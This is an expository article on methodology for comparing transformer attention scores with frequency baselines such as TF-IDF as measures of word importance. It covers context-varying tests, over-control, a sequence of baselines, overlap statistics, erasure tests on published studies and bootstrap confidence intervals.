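Comparing a word's attention scores across its occurrences controls for rarity without a frequency estimate. Every occurrence has the same spelling, length and corpus frequency, so none of these can explain why the score is higher in one place than in another.

Any score based on counts alone is the same for every occurrence of a word in a document, as *Modeling Acoustic-Prosodic Cues for Word Importance Prediction in Spoken Dialogues* (2019) observes of keyword methods such as TF-IDF, so within a document this test always ends in a tie. Between two texts, a word's TF-IDF score differs only if the word occurs more often in one of them, or if one is longer and the formula divides by length. If a tie counts as half a success, word counts score 50% on pairs in which the word occurs equally often and the texts are equally long.

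*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* uses a regression version of this test in its stricter analysis, which includes a separate term for each distinct word.

Scores that vary between contexts don't necessarily pass the test, though. *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks* (2023) measures the gap between each word's lowest and highest importance score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap reached about 0.5 for one model and came closer to 1 for another, so the models do not simply give each word a fixed score. But random scores would vary too, and the gap tends to grow with the number of occurrences. The scores must also be higher where people consider the word more important. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made this comparison for spoken emphasis, and their probe on a model's contextual vectors picked the emphasised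 occurrence 69% of the time.

The cleanest design keeps the text the same and changes only the reader's purpose. In "Thaddeus says the bridge is not safe", the important word is "Thaddeus" if the question is "Who gave the warning?" and "not" if the question is "Can I drive across?". Word frequency, length, position and repetition don't change, so TF-IDF ranks the words the same way for both questions.

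*Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) describes eye-tracking data of this kind for 162 paragraphs with three questions each. The passage needed to answer a question averages 32 of the paragraph's 109 words. Two of the three questions depend on the same passage and the third on a different one, so the same words matter for some readers and not for others.

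Gaze responds to such changes in purpose. In *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020) recorded the gaze of 269 people reading paragraphs from this collection. Those who had seen the question first spent more time on words inside the relevant passage than on words outside it. Those reading normally, without having seen the question, spent slightly less time on the words inside the passage.

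Zou and colleagues needed the same comparison because the words relevant to their questions tended to be long content words, which people look at longer anyway. They had 20 people read the passages without knowing the question. For these people, relevance to the question did not predict reading time, which confirms that its effect on readers who knew the question came from their task.

To test attention, a researcher could give a model the same paragraph with each question in turn and check whether the weights move to the passage needed to answer it. Even if they do, a head might only be attending to words that resemble those in the question. Zou and colleagues found that scores based on this resemblance predicted reading times at around 0.2, so word matching is the right baseline for this test. The test also covers only the part of importance that changes with context, so a score could fail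 it and still correctly rank "bridge" above "the" in every sentence.

### When rarity is a reason for importance

Methods that control for a word's rarity can remove some of the importance that the researcher set out to measure, a problem statisticians call over-control. A rare word often narrows down what a text is about, and people may mark it as important for that reason. In "The volcano erupted", for example, "volcano" is both rarer and more informative than "the", and its rarity may be part of what makes it informative.

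Researchers who study reading and language learning raise similar concerns about their own controls. Portillo López notes that frequent words also tend to be predictable, so part of the apparent effect of frequency may be due to predictability. Mielczarek and Kallmeyer find that the effects of their attention measures disappear once the baseline includes position in the sentence, but argue that this does not necessarily make the measures spurious. Readers have more to remember late in a sentence, so position may be a proxy for memory load.

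The objection about over-control is weaker for word length, because a long word takes longer to read even if it is unimportant. For saliency and gaze, over-control is therefore a less plausible explanation for the drop from 0.68 to 0.31 after controlling for length than for the drop to 0.53 after controlling for frequency.

The best way to answer the objection is to report the agreement both with and without controlling for word frequency and length. In Morger and colleagues' Russian data, attention explained 0.10 of the variation in relative reading time on its own, but added only 0.02 to what frequency and length explained. The other 0.08 overlaps with frequency and length, and the regression cannot show whether it reflects importance or only readers' tendency to look longer at rare and long words. A designer who wants a useful ranking can count the full 0.10, but only the 0.02 can support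 a claim that attention detects something word counts and word length miss.

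## What does it show when attention beats, matches or loses to a frequency baseline?

Each result supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. If attention beats a frequency baseline, its scores contain information that word counts lack, but that information could be as simple as a preference for nouns. If attention matches the baseline, the two methods may still succeed on entirely different words. If attention loses, the result is evidence against one way of deriving importance from the attention weights, not against the model as a whole. Studies that define importance as influence on the model's own prediction mostly omit the comparison with word counts, even those published in 2026.

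### When attention wins

Attention can beat word counts without responding to context. Suppose that "volcano" and "suddenly" are equally rare, and that annotators consider "volcano" the more important word in "The volcano erupted suddenly". Word counts would tie the two words, but a head that gives nouns more weight than adverbs will rank them correctly, even if it doesn't relate either word to the rest of the sentence. A preference for capital letters, long words or early words could produce a win in the same way.

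A researcher can rule out such explanations one at a time with a series of baselines:

| Baseline | How it ranks the words | What a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | By chance | Luck |
| Position | By place in the text, from either end | A preference for early or late words |
| Length | By number of letters | A preference for long words |
| Content words only | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs above all other words | A simple split between content words and grammatical words |
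| Inverse count | By rarity in a large corpus | A preference for rare words |
| TF-IDF with a large corpus | By repetition in the text and rarity across documents | A preference for repeated or topical words |
| Surprisal from a small language model | By how improbable the word is after the words before it | A preference for words that are hard to predict |

The content-word baseline produces many ties, so the researcher can break them at random and average the results over many runs. Capitalization needs no separate baseline if both methods process the text in lower case.

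Surprisal is the only baseline in the series that uses context. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026), which deletes words from a text and has a language model restore them, calls word frequency "only a static proxy for predictability". Deleting the tokens with the lowest surprisal under GPT-2 worked better than deleting by frequency, especially when little of the text remained. An attention score that beats TF-IDF but not surprisal may well use context, but a small model's next-word probabilities would work at least as well. The study also tests a hybrid that sorts tokens into frequency groups and deletes the most predictable ones within each group. Replacing surprisal with attention in this hybrid would show whether attention helps choose between words of similar frequency.

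An attention score that beats each baseline separately may still reflect only a combination of them. Suppose that length and word class each correlate at 0.5 with human labels and are uncorrelated with each other. The best weighted sum of the two then correlates with the labels at √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71. An attention score that correlates at 0.6 beats both baselines but could still be a poorly weighted sum of the two. The last comparison should therefore be with a regression on all the simple properties together, fitted on separate texts.

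Work on prompt compression, which shortens a model's input by dropping tokens, has begun to consider word class. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) tests linguistic rules against eight other methods, one of which ranks tokens by a form of attention rollout. *DiffuMask* (2026) checks its own pruning method by comparing the word classes of the removed tokens with those of the original prompts. In ten random samples from each of three datasets, the two distributions were similar, although on one dataset the method removed punctuation more often and verbs less often than their share of the text would predict. This makes a crude preference for certain word classes unlikely, but the method could still prefer to keep rare words, since removing the most common words in each class could leave the proportions unchanged.

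### When the two tie

If attention and TF-IDF agree equally well with human labels, it is tempting to conclude that the head computes something like IDF. But equal scores say little about whether two methods choose the same words. In this invented example, each method has to find the most important word in four texts:

| Text | Most important word | TF-IDF's choice | Attention's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
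| The volcano erupted | volcano | volcano | erupted |
| The mayor ordered an evacuation | evacuation | evacuation | mayor |
| Thaddeus says the bridge is not safe | not | Thaddeus | not |
| Bring approximately ten | ten | approximately | ten |

Both methods are right half the time, but never on the same text.

For scores that rank all the words, the possible range is just as wide. If two scores each correlate at 0.5 with the labels, the correlation between the two can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Researchers who report a tie should therefore also report how often the methods succeed on the same texts. Suppose that each method finds the top word in 40 of 100 texts. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right on 40 × 40/100 = 16 texts. Cohen's kappa expresses the overlap as a number that is 0 at this chance level and 1 when the methods succeed on exactly the same texts:

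| Texts that both get right | Texts that at least one gets right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 44 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 64 | 0 |
| 4 | 76 | −0.50 |

Attention adds almost nothing to word counts in the top row. In the bottom row, picking the right method for each case would give the correct answer almost twice as often as using either method alone.

Two methods will get some of the same texts right because every method does better on short texts. Comparing texts of similar length reduces this effect. Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common cause. In a ten-word text with one correct word, two methods that pick wrong words independently will pick the same one about one time in nine. If they do so half the time, they probably respond to the same property.

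Even a perfect overlap would not prove that the head computes IDF. The head could instead respond to word length or to the number of pieces a word is split into, both of which correlate with rarity. A researcher could test whether a head uses the IDF information that a probe can find in BERT's vectors by removing the part of each vector that predicts IDF and checking whether the attention weights change.

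The overlap also determines whether it makes sense to combine the two scores. *PIS* (2025), a prompt compression method, multiplies each token's attention score by a version of its TF-IDF, which it calls a corrective measure. Combining them can help only if the two methods fail on different words. Multiplication also heavily favours rare words. With the invented IDF scores used earlier, 9.21 for "Thaddeus" and 0.51 for "not", "not" would need 18 times as much attention as "Thaddeus" to get the same final score.

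### When attention loses

A model can have information about which words matter even when its attention loses to a frequency baseline. On the emphasis task, GPT-2's best head lost to word counts, but the fine-tuned model easily beat them.

An attention readout misses some information in the value vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token receives 71% of the attention on average but accounts for only 14% of the attention layers' output. The readout may also miss information in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately and have no attention weights.

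*Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) also found that attention weights didn't effectively guide the pruning of GPT-2's prompts. It removed tokens in order of their attention weights, taken either from the first layer or averaged over all layers. If the weights identified useless tokens, accuracy should have risen as those tokens were removed and fallen only later. Neither version worked well, and the study used a step-by-step search for better prompts instead. This is evidence against two ways of using attention weights in one small model, but it doesn't show that the model treats all the words in a prompt alike.

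Before concluding that the model lacks information about word importance, a researcher should try other readouts and train a probe on the model's internal vectors. Because the probe learns from labels, the researcher should compare it with a baseline trained on the same labels, such as a regression on frequency, length and word class. If the probe also does worse than its baseline, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the information, although a more complex probe might still find it.

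Word counts are also very hard to beat on some tasks. A search engine mostly has to match the distinctive words of a request, which is what Spärck Jones designed IDF for. *Towards Lossless Token Pruning in Late-Interaction Retrieval Models* (2025) reports that when IDF was used to choose which half of the document tokens to keep in ColBERTv2, a search model that stores a vector for every token, the average quality score over ten datasets fell only from 45.8 to 44.7. An attention score that loses to IDF in search has lost on the task that suits IDF best. *A Brief Comparison of Training-Free Multi-Vector Sequence Compression Methods* (2026) compares random selection, attention and IDF as ways to choose which tokens to keep, which is the right design for this question.

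### Erasure tests

The comparisons so far use human labels or an outside task. When importance means influence on the model's own prediction, researchers usually rely on erasure tests, which remove words in order of their score and record how the prediction changes. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) gives the two standard measures, which come from DeYoung and colleagues. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its prediction for text $x$, and let $r$ be the highest-scoring words:

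$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Removing the fifth of its words ranked most important lowers the probability to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. Keeping only those words gives a probability of 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. A good importance score has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Because the results depend on how many words the researcher removes, many studies average over several percentages. The average for comprehensiveness is called AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve.

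The early tests by Serrano and Smith removed items at the attention layer instead of deleting words from the text. In their classifiers that attend to whole sentences, the decision stayed the same in 84 to 90% of texts whether they removed the sentence with the largest weight or another chosen at random. They also removed items one after another. In every model whose layers mix context into each item before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision after fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They compared attention with a random order and two orders based on gradients, but not with word frequency.

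Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, applied a similar test to BERT and two related models. The table gives the average share of tokens they had to remove before the decision changed, so lower is better:

| Order of removal | Film reviews | News topics | Medical evidence | Reading comprehension | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
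| Attention | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Attention beats a random order on all five datasets. The random order is also a useful check on the gradient method, which barely beats it for film reviews and does slightly worse than it for tweets.

Chrysostomou and Aletras used word counts only as a training aid. They trained models to keep their attention close to the scores of TextRank, a keyword method based on links between neighbouring words. With this training, fewer of the words ranked highest by attention had to be removed to change the model's decision on four datasets (0.42 instead of 0.55 on film reviews), but more had to be removed on news topics (0.53 instead of 0.43). In early trials, training with TF-IDF instead gave comparable but somewhat worse results. Training attention to imitate a keyword score can therefore make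 it a better guide to the model's decisions, but the study does not report how well the keyword scores would do by themselves.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026), in *PR-XAI*, ran one of the largest recent erasure comparisons, with 16 methods on five datasets. Their best method, PR-AG, represents the model as a graph much as attention flow does, but weights each edge by attention multiplied by its gradient. It then runs PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. PageRank follows an imaginary walker who moves at random along the edges, preferring those with large weights, and scores each token by how often the walker visits it. The table gives the average drop in the predicted probability after masking the highest-scoring 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the tokens:

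| Dataset | Raw attention | Attention rollout | Best other method | PR-AG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (short film reviews) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.412 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.371 | 0.380 |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.443 | 0.437 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.396 | 0.402 |

PR-AG beats raw attention by 0.05 to 0.10 in every case, but it leads the best other method by at most 0.009, and on Yelp it comes second. The ranking also depends on the measure. On SST2, the KernelSHAP method trails PR-AG in this table (0.382), but masking its top tokens lowers the classifier's F1 score slightly more than masking PR-AG's.

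None of the 16 methods is a random order or a frequency baseline. But the study also masks the lowest-scoring tokens first, which gives an indirect check against chance. With raw attention, masking the lowest-scoring tokens first lowers the probability by 0.10 to 0.18, while masking the highest-scoring tokens first lowers it by 0.30 to 0.38. A random order would probably fall between the two, so raw attention is very likely better than chance. Word counts might also fall between them, or do better than attention, but we can't tell which from the published numbers.

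The *Contribution Weights* study of Cunningham and Muça Cirone has the same gap, since it includes neither a random order nor word counts. It compares raw attention with three measures that combine attention weights with value vectors, and raw attention did worst. The measure that uses both the length and the direction of the value vectors did best for every model, dataset and removal rate in the main language-modelling test, though the study presents these results as curves without printed values. The study supports the ranking of the four measures, but it does not show that any of them identifies influential tokens better than a list of rare words would.

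Adding word counts to this test would take some care, because they would select the same tokens in every layer. Cunningham and Muça Cirone rank the tokens separately in each layer and set the value vectors of the chosen ones to zero. A fairer test would also average each attention measure over the whole network, so that every method produces one ranking.

### Would word counts do well in an erasure test?

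There is good reason to expect a frequency baseline to do badly. The evidence is direct for sentiment, where Brandl and colleagues' classifiers gained information more slowly when the rarest words were added first than when words were added at random. Models also depend on words that a frequency baseline ranks last. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted stop words from the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.430 to 0.365, a loss of over a third of its margin above guessing. Three other models lost between 0.030 and 0.064. Deleting only the articles lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 0.015.

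Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) suggest a reason for this in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*. Across 186 languages, they found that function words are few, very frequent, and closely tied to particular grammatical structures. Small GPT-2 models trained on ordinary English developed attention heads specialised for these words, and relied on them more than models trained on text with altered function words did. The effect varies between models, however, at least for punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that punctuation tokens are necessary and sufficient to preserve GPT-2's performance in several layers. This was much less true of DeepSeek and not true at all of Gemma.

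None of this proves that common words matter more than rare ones. Razzhigaev and colleagues did not test whether deleting an equal number of content words would do more harm. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) trained models to predict text from an altered earlier context. The models predicted better when that context kept only frequent words than when it kept only rare ones, but the frequent words made up 80% of the text, four times as much as the rare ones. O'Connor and Andreas also found that deleting everything except nouns removed only 20% of the information that the context had provided at medium range. A frequency baseline ranks most nouns above most function words, so it could do reasonably well on this task even though it does badly on sentiment.

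A frequency baseline may do well in an erasure test because the model relies on rare words. A news classifier, for example, may need "Nasdaq" to recognise a business story. Frequency is a confound with human labels, but it would not be one here, because a ranking by rarity would correctly describe the model. But we would learn more about the model from attention than from a word count only if attention beat that ranking.

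A drop in performance after deletion may also reflect unfamiliar input instead of lost information. To separate the two, O'Connor and Andreas compared models trained on shortened contexts with a model given them only at test time. For predictions far from the altered text, the models trained on content words alone did slightly better than those trained on the full text, so the missing function words had carried no usable information. Yet deleting words only at test time made predictions considerably worse. Rare words could be especially affected, because removing a word split into four tokens leaves a larger gap than removing "the".

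### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison gives both methods the same opportunity for tuning. If researchers use labels to select the attention head, they should use the same labels to choose the corpus and formula for word counts. Azarkhalili and colleagues tuned three of the rival methods on a tenth of the test data and left the others, along with PageRank's main parameter, at their default settings. Because the leads were less than 0.01, tuning the remaining rivals could change the order.

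Both methods must also rank the same candidate words. Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded attention sinks from removal in their main test. When they allowed it, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately, because the sinks were removed first. If the test measured only the damage from removals, attention would look very successful. A count table would never remove these sinks early, because it has no entry for a start token and ranks full stops near the bottom. It is best to fix the candidate list in advance, leaving out special tokens and punctuation, and to remove equal numbers of both words and tokens. Otherwise a ranking by rarity deletes more text at each step, since rare words tend to be split into more tokens.

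Researchers should report the difference between the two methods with a confidence interval that shows how much it could vary with the choice of texts. The bootstrap is a simple way to get one. Researchers draw sentences at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then compute the difference between the methods on that sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. They should draw whole sentences rather than individual words, because a word's attention weight and label depend on the other words in its sentence. Treating words as independent would usually make the interval too narrow.

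The width of the interval depends on how often both methods are right on the same texts. Suppose attention finds the top word in 184 of 400 texts and TF-IDF in 160, a lead of six percentage points. If attention alone is right on 32 texts and TF-IDF alone on eight, the interval runs from about 3 to 9 points. If those numbers are 120 and 96, it runs from about −1 to 13, and the same lead could be due to chance. If each method alone is right on 108 texts, their scores are equal, but the interval extends about seven points in either direction, which is too wide to call them equally good.
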